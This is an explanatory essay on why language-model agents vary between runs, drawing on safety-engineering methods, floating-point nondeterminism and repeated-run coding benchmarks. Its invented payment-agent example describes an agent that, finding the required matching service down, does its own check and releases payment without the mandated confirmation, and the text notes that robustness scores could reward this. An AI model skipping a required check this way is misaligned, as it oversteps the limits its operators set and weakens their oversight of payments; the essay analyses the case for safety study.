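# Random variation, context sensitivity and purposive adjustment in language-model agents

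## Language-model agents and how safety engineers describe variable performance

A language-model agent is a large language model that a program runs in a loop. The model picks an action, the program carries it out with a tool such as a search engine, database or payment system, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. Companies already let such agents modify code and manage databases. An agent given the same task twice may do it differently each time. The difference may come from chance, a change in the text the model read, or an obstacle that the agent found a way around.

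Safety engineers have long studied variable performance, mostly in human workers and their organisations, and analysts now apply the same methods to language-model agents. Whether the results are sound depends a good deal on the kind of variation the analyst is studying.

### The agent loop

A language model processes text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or a syllable. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. The model uses the context to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the end of the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the longer text, and the process repeats several hundred times for a reply of a few hundred words. Settings such as temperature change how often the draw picks less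 probable tokens.

A model on its own only produces text. To let it act, engineers agree on a format for a tool call, which is a stretch of output that names a tool and its inputs. When the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the context as text, and the model continues from there. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this exchange between user, model and tools as the core logic of Codex CLI, OpenAI's software agent. The loop ends when the model writes an answer to the user instead of another tool call. A run is one execution, from the first prompt to the last action. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its prompts, model output, tool calls and tool results in order.

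An agent's context grows with every turn of the loop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists standing instructions, tools, outside data and the message history among the things an engineer has to manage in it. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), the Codex loop includes strategies for managing context because of the models' limits. Because the context accumulates, a small difference early in a run can grow. One different word in a search query can return different results, which stay in the context, and every later probability depends on them.

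It also matters whether code or the model chooses the next tool. Anthropic calls a system a workflow if code fixes the path in advance, and an agent if the model directs the process and its own use of tools. In a workflow, code runs a check every time, whereas in an agent the same check runs only if the model writes the call.

### An invented example: the payment agent

In an invented example, a company has an agent that pays its suppliers. A supplier emails an invoice. The agent finds the order number and sends it to a matching service, a separate program that compares the invoice with the company's record of the order and either confirms or rejects the order. The agent's instructions allow it to release the payment only after the service has confirmed the order. The payment tool doesn't enforce this rule and pays whenever the agent calls it. Afterwards, the agent writes a short note for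 the file.

Suppose two runs start from the same model, settings, context and environment, including the same email and the same state of every tool. In both runs, the service confirms the order and the agent pays. One note reads "Order confirmed, payment released", and the other reads "Payment released following confirmation of the order". This is random variation, because the runs differ only as a result of sampling or the arithmetic of the computation.

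In another pair of runs, the supplier changes the layout of its email after the first run. Both versions contain the current order number and an earlier one quoted for reference, but in the reverse order. The agent now sends the earlier number to the service. This is context sensitivity, which means that a change in context causes a change in behaviour, whether or not the change in context matters to the task. Here the new layout does not matter, and a clerk would probably read both emails the same way.

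In the last pair, the matching service works during one run and is down during the other. When it is down, the agent receives an error message, opens the order record, compares the invoice with it line by line, finds that the two agree and releases the payment. This is purposive adjustment, or goal-directed improvisation, in which an agent responds to a condition by changing its means in a way that tends to preserve an outcome. Here the supplier is still paid, but the confirmation that the company wanted before payment never takes place. The case is awkward partly because the payment may well have been correct.

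Researchers who test agents already separate chance from sensitivity to conditions, at least in outline. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure an agent's consistency by repeating each task under identical conditions, and its robustness by rewording the instructions, reordering data fields or making tools fail. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) treats each response as one draw of a random variable, and also lists studies of prompt sensitivity separately from studies that sample the same prompt repeatedly. *Beyond Black-Box Benchmarking* (2025) draws the distinction less clearly. It uses "flow variability" for different execution paths on identical inputs and "natural language variability" for the effects of phrasing, but also includes randomness on identical inputs under the second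 term.

How these schemes treat improvisation is less settled. Rabanser and colleagues compute fault robustness as the agent's accuracy with broken tools divided by its accuracy with working ones, capped at 1, and they expect a robust agent to handle tool errors through "retries or fallbacks". The payment agent used a fallback when it did the match itself. If a tester counts a correctly paid invoice as a success, the improvised run helps the robustness score. The missing confirmation would show up only under a separate measure, compliance, which records violated constraints. Rabanser and colleagues leave compliance out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare but severe violations. That reason is sensible, but a reader who looks only at the overall score could take the improvising agent for the more reliable one.

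### Hazard analysis, STPA and FRAM

Engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for ways a system could do harm, so that they can change the design or add safeguards before the harm occurs. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) define a loss as the loss of anything that stakeholders value and find unacceptable to lose, from human life to reputation. A hazard is a system state that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of environmental conditions. For the payment agent, one loss is money spent on goods that nobody ordered, and the corresponding hazard is that the company releases a payment with no confirmed order behind it. The model misreading an email is a possible cause of a hazard, rather than a hazard itself. Leveson and Thomas warn against confusing hazards with their causes, since an analyst who starts from particular causes easily overlooks the less obvious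 ones.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) treats safety as a control problem. The analyst first identifies the losses and hazards, then draws the system's controllers, the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. For every command, the analyst asks when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if it has a duration, to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the analyst works out scenarios that explain why a controller might do any of these things. Leveson and Thomas use the loss of the Mars Polar Lander to show that looking for component failures is not enough. The lander's legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software registered a touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. Thomas (2023) describes a lander crash of this kind as a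 control loop in which misleading feedback produces a wrong process model (the controller's beliefs about what it controls), which then produces an unsafe command. For the payment agent, the unsafe control action would be "the agent releases the payment when the matching service has not confirmed the order". Leveson and Thomas call the "when" clause the context of the action, a different meaning from the text that a language model reads. They also describe STPA as a worst-case method, so the analyst lists the action even if it seems unlikely or safeguards exist.

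Analysts have begun to include language models in these diagrams. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a class of AI-assisted safety tools, with the language model as one controller alongside a layer of validators and an on-call engineer. The hazards it identifies include a model call that nobody logs and a report emailed while validation errors are still open.

FRAM, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, starts from how people and machines do the work in practice, including when it goes well. In the method, as Hollnagel (2018) sets it out in *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, the analyst describes an activity as a set of functions, each named with a verb phrase such as "to match the invoice" or "to release the payment". Each function has six aspects: input, output, precondition, resource, control and time. The aspects show how functions depend on one another;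 a confirmed match, for instance, is a precondition of releasing the payment. The analyst then considers how each function might vary and whether variations in several functions could damp or amplify one another. The last step is to recommend ways to manage the variability. *Introduction to FRAM* describes damping variability that may lead to unwanted outcomes and amplifying variability that may lead to wanted ones. Hollnagel's examples of technical systems that perform functions include an "intelligent" assistant, so an agent fits the method's format.

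Whether an agent fits the method's explanation of variability is less obvious. Performance variability covers any variation in how a person or machine carries out a function, or in the output, whatever the cause. Resilience engineering, the school FRAM comes from, attributes much of the variability in human work to approximate adjustment, in which people and organisations adapt their work to the conditions they find, with limited time and information. The payment agent's improvised match looks something like approximate adjustment, but its reworded note does not.

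### Random and systematic failure

An older distinction in safety engineering is also relevant to the payment agent. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures. The ILO Encyclopaedia's example of a random failure is wear and tear. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but engineers can estimate how often such parts fail. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification or design. It occurs when a particular combination of inputs or environmental conditions triggers the mistake, and it will recur whenever those conditions do.

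Engineers assign rates to random failures. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the statistics of software failure, reproduces the standard's targets. For a safety function used only occasionally, the lowest safety integrity level requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten demands, and the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* presents these figures as measures for random hardware failures. According to exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, the standards committee left systematic failures out of the calculation because it believed a design change could fix them permanently.

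Under IEC 61508 all software failures are systematic, meaning that a program that fails on a certain input will fail on that input every time. Failures can still occur at random if the inputs arrive at random, and the chapter on Bernoulli and Poisson processes therefore rejects some engineers' conclusion that probability has no place in the analysis of software. Ladkin (2020) calls the subject controversial and confirms, in *What do we know about software reliability?*, that the standard deliberately leaves out such probabilities. Leveson and Thomas oppose using probability, at least in hazard analysis, because they hold that software and humans do not meet the assumption of stochastic failure on which likelihood calculations rest. Both positions have some merit. One can measure a program's failure rate, but the rate depends on the inputs the program happened to receive and no longer applies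 when those inputs change.

A formula makes the point easier to see. Let s stand for a situation, meaning the text the agent starts from together with the state of its tools. Let P(s) be how often that situation comes up, and f(s) the chance of failure when it does. Then

P(failure) = Σ P(s) × f(s), summed over all situations s.

For a conventional program f(s) is either 0 or 1, and all the chance sits in P(s). For an agent that draws its tokens at random, f(s) can lie anywhere in between. The agent is software, yet it may fail on an input today and succeed on the same input tomorrow, which the rule "fails once, fails always" does not allow for. (An engineer could restore the rule by counting the random draws as part of the input, though this helps little if nobody has recorded them.)

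f(s) covers the variation in the payment agent's reworded note, because the output varies while the situation stays fixed. The changed email layout is a different situation, and f(s) may jump from near 0 to near 1 for every email in the new layout, much as it would in a systematic failure. The matching service being down also changes the situation, so this case is formally the same as the new layout. The two cases differ in how the behaviour relates to the goal. Misreading the order number served no purpose, whereas the agent did its own matching to keep the payment moving, and it might have found another way to do so if a different tool had been down.

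An overall failure rate can combine the effects of chance, context and improvisation, but an engineer can't tell from it how to address any of them. The engineer could run the task several times and compare the results, standardize the format of the emails, or block the payment tool until the matching service has answered. It is an open question whether any one of these measures would address all three sources of variation, or whether each source needs its own.

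## What resilience engineering means by approximate adjustment

Suppose a clerk does the payment agent's job by hand. She is supposed to compare each invoice with the order and the warehouse's delivery note before she pays. One afternoon the delivery note is missing, the supplier is threatening to stop deliveries, and the warehouse closes in ten minutes. She phones a colleague there, who remembers seeing the pallets arrive, and she makes the payment. Resilience engineers call this approximate adjustment. They regard it as the ordinary way people get work done, and use it to explain both why work usually goes well and why it sometimes doesn't.

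### Why work needs adjusting

Erik Hollnagel, who created FRAM, starts from the claim that nobody can specify work completely. He argues in his 2018 handbook that this is because people and organisations are not machines, and because a socio-technical system (a workplace made up of people, their organisation and their technology) grows over time more than it is designed. Procedures therefore leave gaps, and people fill them by adjusting their work to the time, tools and information they have, and to demands, conflicts and interruptions. Individuals, groups and whole organisations do this, in planning as well as in single tasks. Because time, materials and information are almost always limited and uncertain, the adjustments are typically approximate. This usually does little harm, because the adjustments are close to what is needed and other people know roughly what to expect and can compensate.

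In *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on health care, Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015) further explain why work cannot be specified completely. They call a system intractable, emergency care being one example, when people only partly know how it works, when describing it takes a great many details, and when it is likely to change before anyone finishes the description. A doctor who had to read and apply all fifty or more pages of a guideline for every patient with a headache would have almost no time to treat anyone. Hollnagel and colleagues also note that some public health systems technically have over 2,000 policies in force, and they expect that work would stop if staff had to consult them continuously.

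They also say that well-engineered systems, such as those in aviation, mining and manufacturing, need little adjustment. An airline can cancel a flight in bad weather, but a hospital often can't postpone treating a patient. An analyst should therefore expect more adjustment in some workplaces than in others, a point that shorter statements of the idea can easily omit.

Resilience engineers distinguish work-as-imagined, which is what managers or designers think should happen under normal conditions, from work-as-done, which is what people actually do as conditions change. For the clerk, work-as-imagined is a comparison of three documents, while work-as-done includes a phone call and a colleague's memory. Hollnagel and colleagues trace the appeal of work-as-imagined to Frederick Taylor's scientific management, which used time-and-motion studies to find the one best method for each job. If such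 a method exists, managers can pursue safety by making people follow it.

FRAM models work-as-done, so the analyst has to find out what people do. Hollnagel recommends interviewing them at their workplace about how they adjust to different conditions, what they do when something they need is missing, and how time pressure affects them. He advises asking about daily routines instead of failures. People take their routines for granted, and may keep quiet about them if the interviewer seems interested in an accident.

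### The efficiency-thoroughness trade-off

Hollnagel uses the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off, or ETTO, to explain why people settle for an approximate fit. In *The ETTO Principle* (2009), he rejects the assumption that failures and successes have different origins and that there is little to gain from studying them together. According to the book's definition, as reproduced in mamund's reading notes (2014), people and organisations frequently, or always, have to trade the time and effort they spend preparing an activity against the time and effort they spend doing it. They tend towards thoroughness where safety and quality matter most, and towards efficiency where output does. They can never maximise both, and an activity can't be expected to succeed without a minimum of each.

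Hounsgaard (2018) describes the same trade-off as one between time to think and time to do. Thinking covers recognising the situation, choosing what to do and planning it. Thinking for too long may leave too little time to act, but a person who thinks too briefly may miss a precondition, choose the wrong action or prepare it badly. Hounsgaard defines efficiency as using just enough resources to reach the objective, and the resources include time, money, staff, mental workload and fatigue. Her examples of the rules people use to save time include "It looks fine" and "It is not really important".

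Such rules survive because they nearly always work. Hollnagel and colleagues use the example of a failure probability of 1 in 10,000, which means that things go right 9,999 times out of 10,000. If a check catches a real problem that rarely, a clerk who skips it and pays ten invoices a day will work for about four years, on average, before she misses a problem, and until then she will probably look efficient.

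One person may also take a shortcut because someone else will be thorough. *FRAM 2009 Impressions* (2009), a set of informal workshop notes, mentions this idea and records a case that Rob Robson of the Winnipeg health authority presented. A man arrived at a hospital, nobody registered him, and he died 34 hours later, although 14 people had had contact with him. The notes are too brief to show whether these people were relying on each other to be thorough, but that would explain how so many could pass him along without noticing that he had not been registered.

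### FRAM's four principles

FRAM rests on four principles: the equivalence of successes and failures, approximate adjustments, emergent outcomes and functional resonance. Approximate adjustment supports the other three.

The principle of equivalence is that things go well and go wrong in much the same way. Hollnagel contrasts it with the "hypothesis of different causes", which holds that a bad outcome must come from a malfunction or an error that someone can find and fix. The principle is hard to believe by itself, and *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* uses approximate adjustment to justify it. People adjust to get an acceptable result, and they usually get one, but because their adjustments are imprecise they occasionally don't. Hollnagel similarly told AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, that even when something goes wrong, people were trying to do what seemed right, given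 their understanding of the situation and the information, time and resources they had. The clerk may have made the same phone call last month, when the goods were in the warehouse, but this time her colleague is thinking of a different delivery.

The principle of emergent outcomes concerns the combined effects of several adjustments. According to Hollnagel, the variability of one function is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a failure, but the variability of several functions can combine to produce a disproportionately large outcome. He calls such an outcome emergent because an investigator can't trace it to the malfunction of a particular part. The conditions behind it may have existed only briefly, though an investigator can still infer that they played a part. Hollnagel and colleagues give the examples of a nurse with a headache and two departments quarrelling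 over resources that day.

Functional resonance is Hollnagel's account of how the variations combine. In physics, a system resonates when small pushes at the right frequency build up into large swings. By analogy, everyday variations in several functions, each too small to notice alone, can reinforce one another until they become noticeable. Approximate adjustment is part of the formal definition, which describes functional resonance as the noticeable variability that can arise "when multiple approximate adjustments coincide".

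### Why "functional" and not "stochastic"

In physics, stochastic resonance occurs when random noise lifts an otherwise undetectable signal above a detector's threshold. FRAM borrows the idea of a threshold but leaves out the random noise. In the handbook, Hollnagel argues that people behave with some regularity, even when they respond to surprises, including those caused by other people. The resonance therefore comes from how the system functions, which is why it is called functional resonance. According to the workshop notes, he said in 2009 that performance variability "is not random but systematic", because people do things in similar ways.

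A little arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose a process has nine steps, and each step finishes early or late at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Early and late finishes partly cancel, and the standard deviation for the whole process is 5 × √9 = 15 minutes. Now suppose instead that the department is short of staff, and that all nine people respond by fitting in other work first, which delays each step by 5 minutes. Nothing cancels, and the process finishes 5 × 9 = 45 minutes late. For n steps, independent random variation grows with √n and a shared response grows with n. (The handbook contains no such calculation. Hollnagel describes FRAM as more qualitative than quantitative, mainly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers.)

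The same regularity makes everyday work run smoothly. Hollnagel writes that in a stable workplace, people's adjustments come to match one another after a while. Warehouse staff know that accounts will ring when a note is missing, so they keep somebody by the phone. If the clerk's behaviour had been random, her colleagues could not have learned to expect it, and an analyst could not have predicted it by asking her what she usually does when a document is missing. Much of FRAM's usefulness therefore depends on the empirical claim that people's responses to conditions are fairly regular. The claim is plausible, but Hollnagel asserts it in his handbook without presenting evidence.

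### Performance variability is the wider notion

The practical part of Hollnagel's handbook shows that adjustment and variability are different things. Resilience engineers often mention them together, so a reader could conclude that they are the same. *Systems Thinking for Safety*, for example, moves directly from the need for continual adjustments to the statement that performance of the same task "will and must vary".

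In FRAM's second step, the analyst describes how the output of each function might vary. Hollnagel distinguishes three sources of this variability. Internal (endogenous) variability comes from whoever or whatever performs the function. For people, he lists fatigue, stress, illness, the time of day, personality and biases in judgement. External (exogenous) variability comes from the conditions of work, such as pressure from colleagues, commercial considerations or, for an organisation, regulators and the weather. The third source is upstream-downstream coupling, in which variation in an earlier function's output affects a later function that depends on it. Hollnagel considers coupling the main source. He expects people to vary often and widely, and organisations to vary widely but slowly.

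Fatigue shows why the wider notion is needed. When a tired clerk types 5170 for 5710, her performance has got worse, but she has not responded to a condition in order to preserve an outcome. If she notices how tired she is and leaves the complicated invoices until morning, she has made an adjustment. Fatigue can therefore cause variability directly or be a condition to which someone adjusts, and an analyst has to look at what the person did to know which. The 2009 workshop notes also support the wider notion, since they list "ingenuity and creativity" as only one of six factors that influence variability, alongside inherent, social, contextual, organisational and external ones.

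Variability from one source can also cause variability of another kind. In Hollnagel's scheme, a precise output meets the needs of the next function, an acceptable one requires some adjustment by the recipient, and an imprecise one needs interpretation or checking, which uses up time meant for other work. If a tired warehouse worker writes an illegible delivery note, his lapse is not an adjustment, but the clerk has to adjust by ringing him.

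A FRAM model contains little information about why an output varies. In the simple description, which Hollnagel recommends as the starting point, the analyst records only the output's timing (too early, on time, too late or not at all) and precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). A more detailed description adds features such as duration, direction, a wrong recipient and the order of steps. The FRAM software has fields only for timing and precision, so the analyst can note the origin of the variability only in a free-text description. The analyst would record a payment as "too late" whether the clerk was exhausted or had spent an hour confirming the delivery. That may be enough to work out the effect on the supplier, but it isn't enough to decide what to do about the delay, because rest would help in the first case and a better delivery record in the second.

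FRAM's formal definition of functional resonance refers only to approximate adjustments that coincide, but the second step of its procedure collects every kind of variability, including the effects of illness and worn parts. Finding a large combined effect in a FRAM model therefore does not show that people's adjustments produced it.

### Four conditions for an approximate adjustment

An analyst needs a test to separate adjustment from other variability. The texts above describe adjustment at length but do not set out such a test, so the following four conditions are a reconstruction from them.

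1. A condition of the work departs from what the plan or procedure specified.
2. The person or organisation doing the work registers the departure.
3. They change their means so as to keep the outcome acceptable.
4. The fit is imprecise because time, information or other resources are limited.

An adjustment requires a departure from prescribed conditions, because *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* gives the mismatch between actual and prescribed conditions as the reason people adjust. The performer must register this departure, since people adjust *to* something, and Hounsgaard puts recognising the situation first under time to think. The change of means reflects Hollnagel's view that people act with the intention of bringing about an acceptable outcome and can carry out a function in different ways. The texts differ slightly on imprecision. The handbook describes adjustments as "typically"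 approximate, while *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM* uses "invariably". If adjustments are only typically approximate, somebody with plenty of time and full information could make an exact one.

The clerk's phone call meets all four conditions. The delivery note was missing, she noticed, she found another way to establish that the goods had arrived, and with ten minutes left before closing time she could get nothing better than a colleague's memory. Her typing error meets none of the first three. If the supplier had changed its numbering system and she had entered the old kind of number, the situation would have departed from what the procedure assumed, but she would not have noticed or changed her method to deal with it.

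To count as an adjustment, the change must have been directed at an acceptable outcome, but the payment need not have turned out to be correct. Correctness can't be a condition under the principle of equivalence, because the same adjustment sometimes ends well and sometimes badly.

Habits are harder to classify. Suppose the clerk began skipping the delivery note when the department was short of staff, and two years later she skips it on quiet days too. At first she was responding to a shortage of time. Now there may be no departure left for her to register, and the shortcut has become her normal method. Hollnagel would presumably still call it work-as-done, and the efficiency-thoroughness trade-off still describes it well. But it no longer meets the four conditions for an adjustment, and an analyst can no longer predict from staffing when she will skip the note.

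### Leveson's criticism

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who co-wrote the STPA handbook, has criticised this account in detail. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) accepts that people adjust and asks who would believe otherwise. She objects to the role Hollnagel gives to performance variability as the common source of success and failure.

One of her arguments is that success and failure have different explanations in the case of car brakes. Brakes that fail to stop the car have varied from their designed performance, while brakes that stop it do so because their performance did not vary. She allows that the principle of equivalence might apply to human behaviour, but finds the conclusion suspect or trivial even there.

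She also argues that "approximate adjustment" describes a type of behaviour but doesn't explain outcomes. If an operator adjusted on both Monday and Tuesday, but went outside safe limits only on Tuesday, an explanation of Tuesday's accident has to include what differed between the two days.

Another criticism is that Hollnagel is too optimistic about people's ability to compensate, which Leveson says depends mostly on the design of the system around them. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, trained operators tried to respond, but the tsunami had flooded the basement containing the electrical equipment they needed. Leveson (2026), in *Safety-III*, holds that people can recover from a hazard only if they can tell it exists, have accurate information in time, and have some means of acting on it. She writes that standard safety engineering treats variability as a concern only when behaviour moves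 outside safe boundaries. Designers should make variation harmless if possible and otherwise constrain it, as they do with locked cockpit doors, even though a locked door may occasionally keep out someone who should get in. Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a software engineer's account of her view, attributes to her the position that accidents invariably result from design errors.

Resilience engineers can answer the argument about brakes with an earlier text, a 2015 white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues. They accept that reasoning in terms of working and failing is valid for technological systems and their components, but reject it for people and organisations. Brakes are therefore not a counterexample to the principle of equivalence, which was never meant to cover them. Hollnagel and colleagues also accept that some bad outcomes come from malfunctions, and they recommend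 combining the older approach, which they call Safety-I, with their own Safety-II, which studies how things go right.

The argument about explanation is stronger. Approximate adjustment explains well why the clerk relied on a phone call at all. But to explain why this payment went wrong when last month's did not, an investigator needs the particular fact that her colleague had a different delivery in mind. Hollnagel partly concedes this when he writes in the handbook that FRAM does not provide an explanation in terms of causes. A resilience engineer could still reply that an investigator who knows only about the colleague's mistake will correct that mistake and miss the routine that allowed it to affect the payment.

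Leveson seems to have a better case than the white paper, which claims that nobody can manage safety by imposing constraints on normal work. Cockpit doors and railway barriers do just that. The 2018 handbook is more moderate, since its final step includes reducing variability that can lead to undesirable results. It is still disputed how an analyst can tell in advance which variability that is. Leveson observes that if engineers could always tell, they could automate the task and would not need the operator.

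The answer to the brake example limits the principle of equivalence to people and organisations, and FRAM assumes by default that technology is stable. This leaves no obvious place for machines such as language-model agents, which can change their methods when something gets in their way.

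## Random variation from sampling and computation

The payment agent worded its file note differently in two runs that started from identical conditions. Such a difference can come from the random draw that picks each token, or from slight variation between runs in the arithmetic that produces the probabilities. A reworded note is harmless, but the same mechanisms can change which tool an agent calls and whether it completes its task.

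### From scores to a random draw

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, put the usual size of a vocabulary at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j.

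The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the payment agent is about to write the first word of its note and has only three possible tokens: "Order" with a score of 2, "Payment" with 1 and "Invoice" with 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107, so the probability of "Order" is 7.389 / 11.107, or about 0.665.

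| Token | Score | T = 2 | T = 1 | T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Order" | 2 | 0.506 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| "Payment" | 1 | 0.307 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| "Invoice" | 0 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At a temperature of 1, "Order" is about 2.7 times as likely as "Payment". Halving the temperature squares that ratio, to about 7.4. Runs become more alike at lower temperatures, but even at 0.5 the note would begin with a word other than "Order" about 13 times in 100. The formula doesn't work at T = 0, because it would divide by zero. At that setting, software instead takes the token with the highest score every time, which engineers call greedy decoding.

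Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens before the draw. The software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the shortest list from the top whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to sum to 1. With p = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, "Order" and "Payment" together reach 0.910, so the software drops "Invoice" and draws between the other two with probabilities of 0.731 and 0.269.

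The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that produces the same series of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal point out that sampled output is therefore reproducible if the seed, model, context, decoding settings and numerical environment all stay the same. But fixing the seed doesn't stop a web page or a database row from changing. If a tool returns something new, the environment has changed, and the resulting difference between runs is not random variation in the sense defined earlier.

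### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Even at temperature 0, where tokens are not sampled at random, the same context often produces different outputs because of how computers add numbers.

Models do their arithmetic in floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it gets 1,004 at each step, rounds it to 1,000, and ends with a total of 1,000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair again gives 1,000, but the second gives 8, and the machine rounds their sum of 1,008 to 1,010.

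In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He argues that ordinary text generation involves no operation in which the order of additions depends on which core of the graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. He rejects, for language models, the popular explanation that output varies because a GPU does many additions at once and combines them in whatever order they finish.

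He attributes most of the variation to batching. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, give the example of a GPU adding up a row of four numbers. If the row is alone in the batch, the GPU splits it between two processors, and each adds one pair. If there are four rows, the GPU has enough work to give each processor whole rows, and the processor adds each row from left to right. In the three-digit example, the same request would produce 1,010 on a quiet server and 1,000 on a busy one.

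The server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would give the same outputs. But a company running an agent on a shared server does not see or control the other customers' requests. Those requests are not in the agent's context, so their effect is random variation rather than context sensitivity.

He tested how much this matters by asking a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. He got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true. The other differences came later in the text.

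He fixed this by rewriting the GPU routines, called kernels, so that they add each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for his explanation, because the prompt, model and temperature stayed the same and only the kernels changed.

Rounding differences in the last digits matter only if they change which token has the highest score, which is most likely when two tokens are nearly tied. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, found that tiny disturbances either vanish or grow rapidly in the early layers of a model. They also set up a near-tie between two tokens, changed the model's numerical input by up to one hundred-millionth in each direction, and recorded which token won at each point on a grid of these changes. Neighbouring points gave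 different winners about 16% of the time. They created the near-tie on purpose, so the 16% isn't an estimate of how often ordinary text is this unstable.

Variation also has causes other than batching. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines differences that appear when a server reuses stored results for the beginning of a prompt instead of recomputing them. The experimenters sent each request alone, which ruled out batching as the cause. Reuse may matter particularly for agents, because each turn's context begins with the text of the previous turn and reusing stored results saves a lot of computation. *Vosti* (2026) adds that servers may split long prompts into pieces or compute several possible next tokens together. It concludes that the whole system has to be deterministic, because invariant kernels can't correct for a scheduler that gives them different input.

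*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) raises the possibility that numerical differences also affect runs at higher temperatures. Suppose the probability of "Order" shifts from 0.665 to 0.666 because the server is busier. With the same seed, the software will still pick the same token in about 999 draws out of 1,000, but in the other one the random number falls between the old and new probabilities and the pick changes. A long run has thousands of draws, so fixing the seed is not enough to reproduce it.

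Providers could remove much of this variation, but that would slow their servers. In He's test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of his two deterministic versions. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74% in the amount of text a server can produce. In *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling eleven requests produced 931 tokens per second in total, but only about 415 when one request required deterministic output. This slowdown may be why engineers mostly use deterministic generation for debugging. Zhao and colleagues offer a faster method, in which the server reads each prompt separately and then fills every batch to a fixed size. It produced 15% to 324% more text than batch-invariant kernels. They guarantee identical output only on servers with the same hardware and software, so an upgrade could still change the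 output.

The practical effect is easy to overstate. *MemCode* (2026) reports six runs of a 1,540-question test about long conversations, all at temperature 0. The best and worst scores differed by 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. A stable total can hide some variation, since two runs can get the same number of questions right without getting the same ones right. Still, one such run would estimate the average nearly as well as six, though agents that take many steps are a harder case.

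### How a small difference grows during a run

In a single answer, a different token can change only the text that follows it. In an agent, some of that text is a tool call. Hydari and Iqbal describe the agent loop as a cycle in which the agent's state leads to an output, the output to an action, the action to an observation, and the observation to a new state. A changed token can affect every step of this cycle. For example, changing one word in a search query can return different records, which then become part of the agent's new state.

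A rough calculation shows why long runs rarely repeat. Suppose a second run has probability p of departing from the first at each decision. The probability that it has departed at least once after n decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If p is only 0.1%, it is still almost 10%. The formula assumes that p is the same at every decision and that departures are independent. It also counts departures that don't affect the task, so it estimates how often runs diverge, not how often they fail.

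Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave an agent using Qwen3-32B the same task twice at temperature 0. The task was to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were the same in both runs. Then the first run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second with "Let me check the Django source code". In its next command, the first run searched a single file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first run put the new method in the wrong place and broke the program, and the second found the right place and completed the task.

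The two texts diverged before any tool had run, so the environment can't have caused the divergence. It is less certain that token 94 decided the outcome, because the runs could have diverged again at any later point. A single pair also doesn't show whether a broad search usually leads to success. Finding out would require restarting the agent many times from each version of the sentence and comparing success rates.

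Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) train a neural network on repeated runs to estimate, at each turn during a run, how far the remaining turns are likely to diverge (*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*). An agent could then, for example, hand over to a person before a turn with a high estimate.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

The Django case comes from an experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems with automatic tests that check the solution. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the programs that run the agent loop) and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on every problem, producing 60,000 trajectories.

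Researchers often run an agent once and publish the share of problems it solved. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, and the best and worst single-run scores for each differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. A reported improvement of two or three points could therefore be luck. They calculate that reliably detecting a real difference of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

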